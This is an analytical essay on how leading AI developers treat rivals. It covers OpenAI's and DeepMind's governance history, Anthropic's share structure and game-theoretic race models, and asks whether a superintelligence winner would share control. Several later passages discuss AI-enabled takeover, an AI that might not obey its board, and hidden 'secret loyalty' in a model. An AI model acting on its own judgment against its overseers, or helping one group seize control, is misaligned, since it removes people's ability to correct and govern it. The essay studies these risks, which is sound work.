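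After the talks failed, Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, arguing that this was the only way to compete with Google. According to OpenAI, the staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018, shortly after warning that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". OpenAI says it later offered him equity several times and he declined. The last offer in the messages it published dates from October 2022, five months before he started xAI. OpenAI was thus willing to give a departed founder a stake before he became a competitor, but nothing published suggests that the stake came with a vote or that OpenAI repeated the offer afterwards.

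### DeepMind's attempts to get away from Google

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they tried to attach conditions. Hassabis made the sale depend on limits to military use, according to the post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. The founders also wanted an ethics and safety board. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, pressed Google hardest for it, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. But some of the outsiders DeepMind invited to discuss safety, including Musk, went on to found OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed.

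It is one of the few cases in which a leading developer gave future rivals any role in its oversight. The role was advisory and short-lived, and it did not reassure them or stop them from competing. A developer that remembers this may be less willing to give competitors a role in its own oversight.

The founders then tried to take DeepMind out of Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports this from Mallaby's book. The founders proposed a partial spin-out and also a legal structure that non-profit groups use. In April 2021, Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a *Wall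 Street Journal* story, adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Google could say no because DeepMind could not afford to leave. Hoffman's pledge of a billion dollars would have paid for two to four years of staff and offices, and DeepMind would still have had to buy or rent the chips that Google supplied. That estimate is based on a January 2018 email to Musk, in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 running costs at around $250 million, excluding computing power, and guessed that they had since doubled.

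The condition on military use outlasted the spin-out plan but did not hold either. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wanted, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to prevent the deal, failed and resigned.

DeepMind's founders are the best available example of what happens to AI developers inside a larger company, though the parallel with a defeated rival is loose because DeepMind had not lost a race when it sold itself to Google. The founders got a great deal of money and important jobs. Hassabis now runs Google's AI research and clearly has influence there, but he has it because Google values him. When the founders asked for rights that Google could not take back, Google refused.

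### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The four directors who fired him were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had all the formal authority they needed, because they controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company.

That weekend the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. Sutskever described the episode in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The board held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. He recalled that the merger did not go ahead because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According to press reports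 at the time, the board approached Dario Amodei, who turned the proposal down.

Sutskever did not say what the obstacles were, but some are easy to guess. Amazon and Google had recently invested in Anthropic, while OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft held a licence to its technology. Anthropic would also have taken over a company whose staff were preparing to leave.

This is the closest two leading developers are known to have come to merging, and it would have given Anthropic's leaders control over OpenAI. It had little to do with the stop-and-assist clause, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's board was offering control to a smaller competitor during a crisis, which is some evidence that people at the top of a leading company can prefer a rival's management to their own. It is much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it had won and felt secure.

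On the Monday, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signers wrote that they might otherwise join a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman were to lead, and Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everybody. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board.

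OpenAI's staff won against the directors, even though only the directors had votes. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth very little, so legal control of it would have been of little use to the directors. The threat to move to Microsoft was also believable, because Microsoft had the chips, the money and the rights to OpenAI's existing models, so the staff could carry on with much the same work there. If they had threatened to retire, or to found a start-up without any computing power, the board might have waited for them to calm down.

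Some signers may not have been ready to move. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and many employees had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI. But the board could hardly find out who was bluffing without risking the loss of the company.

The board existed to be able to remove the chief executive, and when it removed Altman, the employees forced it to reinstate him. They defeated a check on the company, though people sometimes cite the episode as proof that staff can check a powerful developer. The employees may have been right about Altman, and the board may have handled the firing badly. Even so, employees with shares and a popular boss will not reliably side with whoever is trying to restrain the company, and there is even less reason to expect them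 to side with a competitor.

In 2017, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once OpenAI was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Six years later, employees' threat to leave was still enough to reverse the board's firing of Altman, which Sutskever had voted for. But the argument was about a later stage of AI development, so it may still prove right.

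### What the Musk trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they "stole a charity" by moving its work into a for-profit company. He wanted OpenAI to pay its nonprofit arm $130 billion or more (some outlets reported $150 billion), and he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

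Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a lot of evidence about how these people dealt with each other. Former directors testified about the 2023 firing of Altman, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) mentions Brockman's diaries, testimony on how far OpenAI's founders had set out to overtake Google, and texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg, who both ran rival developers, discussed trying to buy OpenAI together. Musk led a group, without Zuckerberg, that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. In that case, the owners of companies that were behind were prepared to pay for control rather than wait for a winner to offer them a role in governance.

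On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit since 2017 and had registered a company for the purpose himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge thought the appeal would be hard to win because when he knew was a question of fact.

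Musk was right that the court had not ruled on the merits, so it remains open whether a developer's founders can legally abandon the purpose for which they took donations. His lawsuit also shows how hard it is for a competitor to bring such a case. He got into court because he had been a donor and co-founder, and OpenAI's lawyer still called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Zuckerberg or Hassabis, who never gave OpenAI money, would have had a harder time. A lawsuit that takes more than two years to reach a verdict would also be a slow remedy against a winner whose AI improved every month.

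### Who owns whom

Several of the largest technology companies own stakes in more than one leading developer. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in the same deal, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). In March 2026, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI and Amazon invested $50 billion, although Amazon had been one of Anthropic's largest backers for years. Fortune (2026) names Amazon and Google as the early investors with the most to gain from Anthropic's listing.

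Google is the clearest case of one developer holding shares in another. According to court filings that *The New York Times* obtained in 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own at most 15%. It had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer. New investment since then will have changed the percentage. Amazon's position is similar. Its accounts, quoted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, describe its holding as "nonvoting preferred stock". That stock accounted for most of a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter.

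Anthropic kept this arrangement when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus divides the shares into five classes, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
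| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board |
| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |

Class N shares have no votes while a strategic partner holds them, but they generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google's holding is in this class, as seems likely, Google can profit from Anthropic's success and sell its shares whenever it likes, but it can't use its investment to influence what Anthropic does. Delaware law does usually give a class of shares a vote on changes that would damage that class's own rights. This would protect a rival's stake in some cases without giving the rival any say over the AI.

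The founders' single Class F share gives them a majority of the votes regardless of how many other shares they own. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of them decides, so four people can settle most shareholder votes. Each founder also keeps about 3.2% of the Class A shares, or 1.6% of the total vote, by Financial Express's figures. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61%.

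Anthropic's voting structure is close to what Brockman and Sutskever asked Musk for in 2017, since no one person has control. Other former OpenAI people built it and divided the power among themselves. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus warns that the structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder. Nobody could therefore buy control of Anthropic the way Musk tried to buy control of OpenAI.

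The founders cannot choose most of the board, however. That power belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust does not run the business from day to day, but it could replace a majority of the directors if it thought the founders were abusing a lead. This check depends on the trustees' willingness to use it. OpenAI's directors used a similar legal power in 2023 when they fired Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of them left the board, which is likely to discourage others from trying.

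OpenAI similarly separates voting power from financial stakes. When it restructured in October 2025, it said the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit, held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 will have reduced these percentages. The Foundation can appoint directors regardless of the size of its stake, and Microsoft's larger stake did not give it the same power.

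If OpenAI or Anthropic reached superintelligence first, several competitors and suppliers would already have a stake in it. But the decisive votes would belong to seven founders and five trustees at Anthropic, or to the Foundation's directors at OpenAI. The stakes would also belong to companies, so a Google DeepMind researcher would benefit from Anthropic's success only to the extent that he or she owned Google shares.

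Since Anthropic's listing, people at rival developers have also been able to buy its Class A shares. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to sell up to 20% of the offering to individual investors. An OpenAI engineer worried about losing the race to Anthropic can buy shares as insurance, subject to any rules on trading. The shares also carry votes, though all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the total. The insurance is cheap only while the race is undecided, because the share price would presumably jump once investors believed that Anthropic had won.

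### Staff as a group

Staff often move between these companies. Sutskever left Google for OpenAI and, by Brockman's account, gave up millions in pay. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020. In early 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay. Pay has risen a great deal since then. In June 2025, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

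California law makes it fairly easy for researchers to move between developers. The state's courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so an employer that wants to keep its know-how has to rely on trade-secret law. xAI sued OpenAI under trade-secret law over Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, and a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026. *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal secrets. A losing developer's researchers could therefore apply for jobs at the winner without any agreement between the two companies.

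Employees who change companies one at a time get good pay but not much influence over policy. Google lost one researcher when Turner resigned, and the deal with the Department of War went ahead. The OpenAI letter worked because nearly all the employees threatened to leave at once for the same employer, over a demand that the board could meet that week.

In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" brought together staff from different developers over the speed of AI development. Their demand is harder to back with a threat than the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023, when they could say that they would go to Microsoft. People who want every leading developer to slow down gain nothing by moving to another one that is going just as fast. They would have to stop work entirely, at several companies at once, and give up very high pay while their employers looked for replacements. The letter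 therefore carries less leverage than the one from 2023, even though it represents people at more companies. It can still help executives and politicians who already want a slowdown to justify one.

### What would be left if AI did the work

Staff have this leverage only while developers need people. If AI could do the research, a company could let its researchers leave and run more copies of its system, and the board could have accepted the mass resignation threatened in the 2023 letter. People who worry about AI-enabled coups pay attention to the replacement of staff for the same reason. Employees of the losing developers would lose their chance of a job at the winner at about the same time as they lost their ability to bargain for anything else.

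Employees would lose their leverage gradually. While AI did most of the research but people still supervised it, a few engineers with the right access could matter more than 700 colleagues without it. The winning developer would have good reason to treat those engineers well, which might benefit them personally but would not help rivals unless the engineers cared about them.

A researcher who had been paid partly in Anthropic stock would still own it after losing the job, because owning shares does not require working, and Google would keep its stake too. The value of those shares would then depend on whether the people in control paid out the profits. Shareholders can't ordinarily force a company to pay dividends, and outside shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders.

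The founders' and the trust's votes would also survive on paper, with one odd exception in Anthropic's rules. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems that share and the employees' Class E shares for nothing. Founders who retired because an AI ran things better than they did could lose their majority after about 18 months, and employees would lose their narrow votes too. After superintelligence, most of what mattered could happen within those 18 months, though the rule might be a sensible safeguard at an ordinary company.

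The suppliers are probably in the best position. An AI that replaces a company's researchers still needs chips, electricity and data centres, and more of them as it does more work. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft as part of its deal with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Google also supplies it with computing power. A winner that depended on a rival's data centres would have a reason to keep that rival content, much as DeepMind had to accept Google's answer because it needed Google's money and machines. Google would probably gain more influence over Anthropic by threatening to withhold capacity than from its non-voting shares. This advantage would last until the winner built or bought enough capacity of its own, which takes years now but might take less time with a superintelligence planning it.

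Rivals that consist mostly of talented people, such as Safe Superintelligence, would have no such lever.

Even the legal votes depend on somebody carrying out the result. When a board replaces a chief executive, employees change the passwords, lawyers file the papers and banks accept the new signature. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems did the staff's work, the directors would need the systems to obey them rather than the dismissed executive. Anthropic's trustees could vote to remove the directors, but the vote would take effect only if whoever gave Claude its instructions, or Claude itself, accepted it.

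## Why a leader might share control, and whether the promise would hold

A leading developer has to decide how to treat its rivals before it has won, while they can still hurt it. Once it has won, they would seem to have little left to bargain with if AI can do the work of its staff. Before then, a rival that expects to lose everything may take risks with safety to avoid losing, and a disaster at one company could ruin the others too. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this situation, but they chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the models can't predict whether anybody will make a deal. They are more useful for working out who would gain from one, and when.

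### Why the losers matter to the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

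A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and overtaking is then worth about s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Staying behind is at least as good as long as s is no more than d/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

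| Enmity | What the leader's success is worth to the follower | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.4, for example, the follower gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to cut corners on safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.36 by staying behind, so it would try to overtake.

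The lead varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the average chance of disaster. If the two capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, that average is 83% at an enmity of 1, 67% at 0.5 and 35% at 0.2.

In this model, anything that makes losing more bearable lets the leader be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. A vote, a stake or a job for the losers' people could do the same, if they valued it and expected to get it. Which of the three would work depends on what the losers fear. A stake would reassure an investor, but it would have done little to reassure Musk in 2016, when he was worried about what Hassabis would do with AGI.

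### What the leader gains by sharing

In the 2013 model, the leader gives up nothing when enmity falls, but a simple extension can include an agreement to share the winnings. Suppose the lead is still 0.2 and the enmity 1, and both teams agree that the winner will give the other 30% of the value. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower now gets 0.7(s − 0.2) by overtaking and 0.3s by staying behind. The leader can therefore raise safety from 0.2 to 0.35 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.25, because the larger chance that the AI works more than makes up for the 30%. If they agree on 45%, the leader can choose complete safety and has an expected payoff of 0.55.

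But the leader gains only if the agreement binds both teams. If only the leader promises the 30%, a follower that overtakes keeps everything, which makes overtaking more attractive. The leader can then maintain safety of about 0.29, and 70% of that is 0.2, exactly what it expected without the promise, though the follower is better off and everybody is somewhat safer. So a developer has much more reason to join a mutual agreement than to announce a generous policy on its own, which may be part of why the developers' published documents offer their rivals so little.

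Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, did a similar calculation for a pledge to give winnings to good causes instead of to rivals. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms consider money given to those causes 20% as bad as a disaster. In their formula, the effective enmity then drops from 1 to 0.56, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.36. Firms gain more from such a pledge when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues found that a pledge made before anyone is ahead can in theory give complete safety and raise every firm's expected payoff, although they had expected a trade-off between safety and profit.

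### What changes in later models

Armstrong and colleagues used a simple model. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, a disaster is equally bad for all of them, and each team chooses its level of safety once, without being able to react to the others. The model also ends when a team wins the race, so it doesn't cover whether the winner would keep a promise.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan models a race among three developers. Each has a company that is worth something if there is no catastrophe, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. In the main case, the winner ends up with two thirds of the industry's value and each loser with a sixth. The developers race at a speed that carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure that Gan took from a scenario and does not offer as an estimate. If the prize is smaller,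 so that the winner gets half and each loser a quarter, the risk falls to 49%. With two developers instead of three, it falls from 75% to 53%, which suggests that a merger could reduce the risk about as much as a fairer split.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. When Gan assumes a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed, much less of the danger comes from the prize, and more comes from each developer ignoring the harm it might do to the others.

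More competitors make the race worse in most of these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that each extra firm shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Sharing the winnings makes winning less important, but it doesn't remove the fear of catastrophe.

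The models differ on how much one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too. Gan also finds that competitors slow down, but only modestly. When one of the three developers in his model almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three would reduce the risk to 6%. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

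A leader might also hold back without promising anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger starts once the leading AI gets ahead of the safety research. If the danger is high enough, the leader runs ahead by a certain distance and then pauses until either the safety research or its rival catches up. The rival gets another chance to compete rather than a seat on the leader's board, and its founders would probably prefer that. At low levels of danger both firms race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible.

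This kind of restraint works better when firms can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide its best systems for a while has more reason to cheat, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, however, more information raised the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk was 75% if nobody knew anyone's capability and 83% if everybody knew everyone's. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can raise or lower the risk among states, which compete less when they discover they are far apart. The models in which firms can react are the better guide to promises, because a rival has to be able to see whether the leader is doing what it said.

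Even good monitoring may not be enough without trust. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another model by the same two economists, each firm would stop if it knew the other would, but suspects that the other may be a firm that never will. If trust is low, both carry on until there is a disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm waits to see the other stop first. Amodei described much the same difficulty at Davos in January 2026, saying that he would prefer everyone to slow down but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

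A little evidence from human participants supports the idea that a leader should worry about rivals who are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Playing a game in an experiment is very different from running a company, though. Not all losing rivals will be equally dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may also hang back on purpose to learn from their rivals' mistakes.

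### Sharing as insurance

Developers could want a deal even if they didn't care about safety, because each of them might lose. Suppose five equally matched developers are competing for everything that superintelligence will bring, and each values resources by their square root. The square root reflects the fact that a person's first billion dollars matters more to them than their tenth. If all of it is worth 1, a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of getting everything is worth 0.2.

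Suppose five developers have equal chances of winning a race, and each values a share of the total at the square root of that share. If they race, each has a one-in-five chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.2 on average. If they agree to split it equally, each is guaranteed a fifth, which is worth about 0.45, more than twice as much. Each should prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the race, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

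The argument depends on valuing resources by their square root. If twice as much is always worth twice as much, the certain fifth and the gamble are both worth 0.2, and nobody has a reason to sign. People who want money for themselves are unlikely to think this way, but people who want to remake the world might, because they can always use more resources for that. Investors who already own shares in several developers also need little extra insurance. The argument is therefore strongest for founders and staff with fairly ordinary personal ambitions, but founders of AI companies don't usually describe their ambitions as ordinary.

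The case for sharing can also fail if the developers want to keep each other out. Suppose each would lose 2 if any rival had any power. Sharing then gives 0.45 − 2, or about −1.55. Racing gives a one-in-five chance of 1 and a four-in-five chance of −2, which averages −1.4, so racing is better. But this holds only when a rival having any power is more than about 1.2 times as bad as owning everything is good. A developer with a milder dislike of its rivals should still share, because if it races, one of them will probably end up in charge.

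Unequal chances change the terms of a deal but don't rule one out. A developer with a 60% chance of winning would want at least 36% of the total, and four others with a 10% chance each would accept 1% each. That leaves 60% to bargain over. Overconfidence is a bigger problem. If five founders each think they have a 50% chance of winning, each will hold out for at least 25%, and their minimum demands will add up to 125% of the total.

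A developer that is sure of winning wants to keep everything for itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument that a country confident in its lead may be more inclined to race if everyone knows what it takes to build superintelligence. Developers therefore have to agree to share while the winner is still uncertain. Their deal also has to cover control, which is harder to divide than money. For example, if five developers have equal votes and decide by majority, three of them can take everything from the other two.

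### The commitment problem

Both arguments have the same weakness. The leader benefits from its promise before it wins, when rivals hold back or sign the deal, but it has to share control afterwards. By then, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would leave the leader worse off, or if it cares about keeping promises for their own sake. Its rivals can work this out in advance, so they may not believe the promise even if the leader is sincere.

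Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's economics prize, describes how an elite may promise reforms that would benefit a whole society, but nobody believes the promise because the elite would gain by breaking it. Acemoglu, who shared the prize, traces the problem to the lack of any outside agency strong enough to make the powerful keep their agreements.

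Being unable to commit to a deal can lead to fights that neither side wants. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the classic argument from Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly, so two states should both prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. They may fight anyway because they have private information about their strength or because they can't commit to the settlement. The post argues that this could lead to a pre-emptive war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

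Companies would use lawyers and lobbyists instead of armies, but the logic is similar. Suppose the leader and a rival are dividing something worth 100. Today the rival has an even chance of getting all of it by persuading the government to step in, and the fight would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 40 to each side, so both should prefer an even split. In a year the rival's chance will be only 10%, so fighting will be worth nothing to it and the leader could keep everything. If the rival doesn't trust the leader to give it half then, it should fight now, and the leader too can expect 40 instead of 50.

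Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem, including the kind that arises when two sides bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power. A rival that handed over its chips or its best researchers in exchange for a promised seat on the board would face this problem, because it would be giving up what it needed to make the leader keep the promise.

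### Why superintelligence could make promises cheap to break

In the example, the penalty for breaking a promise is 50. Perhaps 15 of that comes from staff who would resign in protest, 15 from suppliers and customers who would leave, 15 from courts and regulators, and 5 from future partners who would no longer trust the company. A winner whose AI does the work could lose its staff without much trouble. If it could also make its own chips, outargue any lawyer and manage without partners, the penalty might well fall to 5.

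The winner's own employees face the same risk as its rivals. Myerson (2008) writes that a leader competing for power needs many active supporters and must promise them rewards, but may be tempted to ignore their claims once established in power with all rivals defeated. An engineer who relies on the winner's gratitude is therefore in a weak position, as is a competitor's engineer who has been offered a job once the race ends.

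The loss from keeping a promise can change too. If the leader promised its rivals a fixed sum of money and then became ten times richer, paying might feel like a loss of 2 instead of 20, and it would still pay even if the penalty for breaking the promise were only 5. But control over a superintelligence is worth far more than control over a software company, so the leader could lose more by giving rivals a promised vote, just as the penalty for refusing shrank. Rivals should therefore find a promise of money easier to believe than a promise to share control.

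Nobody knows how quickly the leader's advantage would grow. If it grew slowly, the leader would depend on chip factories, power companies and governments for years, and would have to keep most of its promises during that time. The danger is greatest if the shift in power is fast and everyone expects it.

### Making the deal early

The obvious response is to make the deal before any developer is ahead. Agreement is easier then, because none of them knows whether it will be giving or receiving. Bova and colleagues suggest that a pledge should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that nobody has to commit first. They also found that firms would rarely want to back out after learning each other's capabilities.

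But in that comparison the race is still going on, and even the leader has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, which it no longer has after the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and so avoid paying. Signing early settles the terms of the deal but doesn't stop the winner from breaking them later.

It would help more if the leader gave its rivals benefits early. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, since either side can stop cooperating if the other does. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. A leader could similarly give its rivals shares or computing power every month for as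 long as they held back. The arrangement would break down near the end, when the leader no longer needed them to hold back, but the rivals would keep what they had already received.

### Contracts, courts and governments

Shares have an advantage over promises because the rival already owns them. The winner would have to take them away, which is harder to do quietly than failing to hand something over. It may also have a reason to leave them alone. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, argues that an elite can gain by protecting other people's property, because people won't invest if they expect the elite to seize the results. This would protect a rival's stake, without giving it a vote, for as long as the winner wanted outsiders to invest. The winner would want that while it still needed other people's data centres, but might not once it could build everything itself.

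Contracts and shares both rely on courts to enforce them. A company's promises are easier to enforce than those of the rulers Acemoglu had in mind, because the state has power over the company. A court can seize a company's bank accounts and fine its directors, and today no AI company could resist that. But courts are slow, as Musk's lawsuit showed, and a winning developer wouldn't have to defy a court openly if it could appeal and delay until the judgment no longer mattered.

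A government could act faster by cutting off a data centre's electricity or blocking its chip imports, and it could promise rivals in advance that it would do so if the winner broke the agreement. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September 2026, Washington instead gave them the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Gan notes that the accord commits these companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. These omissions make it a weak guarantee for everyone.

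A guarantee from a government stronger than the winning developer would have two problems. The government would have to stay stronger, which probably means having comparable AI of its own or keeping control of something the winner can't replace. It would also have to keep its own promises. A government that can force the winner to share with its rivals can also keep the winner's technology for itself, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust an American guarantee.

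### Relying on the AI or on the winner's conscience

Superintelligence might also provide a new way to keep promises. The winner's AI would be doing most of the work, so its developers could train it to refuse any order that broke the agreement. If they know how to make a superintelligence safe, they can presumably also train it to honour a contract. OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't think anyone has solved alignment well enough yet, but a winner that hasn't solved it is in more danger from its own AI than from its rivals.

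The rivals would be hard to convince. They would need to inspect how the winner had trained the system, look for a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group) and check that the copy in use was the one they had inspected. The winner would also have to be unable to retrain it alone, perhaps because several companies held the keys. All this would have to be in place before the system became powerful enough for the winner to ignore the inspectors. No developer currently gives its competitors anything close to this access.

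The winner might be decent, and generosity would be a small sacrifice for somebody who owned everything. Suppose the winner values resources by their square root and cares a tenth as much about a rival as about itself. It then does best by giving the rival about 1% of everything, even if nobody can force it to. If it instead values resources in proportion to their amount, it gives nothing. A winner this mildly generous would give away money rather than share control, because sharing control would mean giving up more.

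Rivals can't see how much a winner cares about them. Brockman and Sutskever had the same difficulty with Musk in 2017, and sensibly judged him by how he negotiated. Good behaviour that puts a developer at a disadvantage during the race, such as letting inspectors in or slowing down while ahead, is better evidence than what its founders say about themselves, though a person can still change after winning.

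### Giving rivals real power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. They could have offered the poor money instead, but payments in one year didn't guarantee payments in the next. The vote changed who would hold power in future, so the poor could protect their own gains. On this view, a vote is worth more to a rival developer than a stake, because the developer can use the vote to defend its stake.

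*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* argues that elites may have to create democracy when citizens can threaten revolution, repression is expensive and nobody believes promises of concessions. A developer with a superintelligence might be able to suppress its rivals very cheaply. It would then face no such pressure to share control, and any vote it had granted would matter only if somebody could enforce the result.

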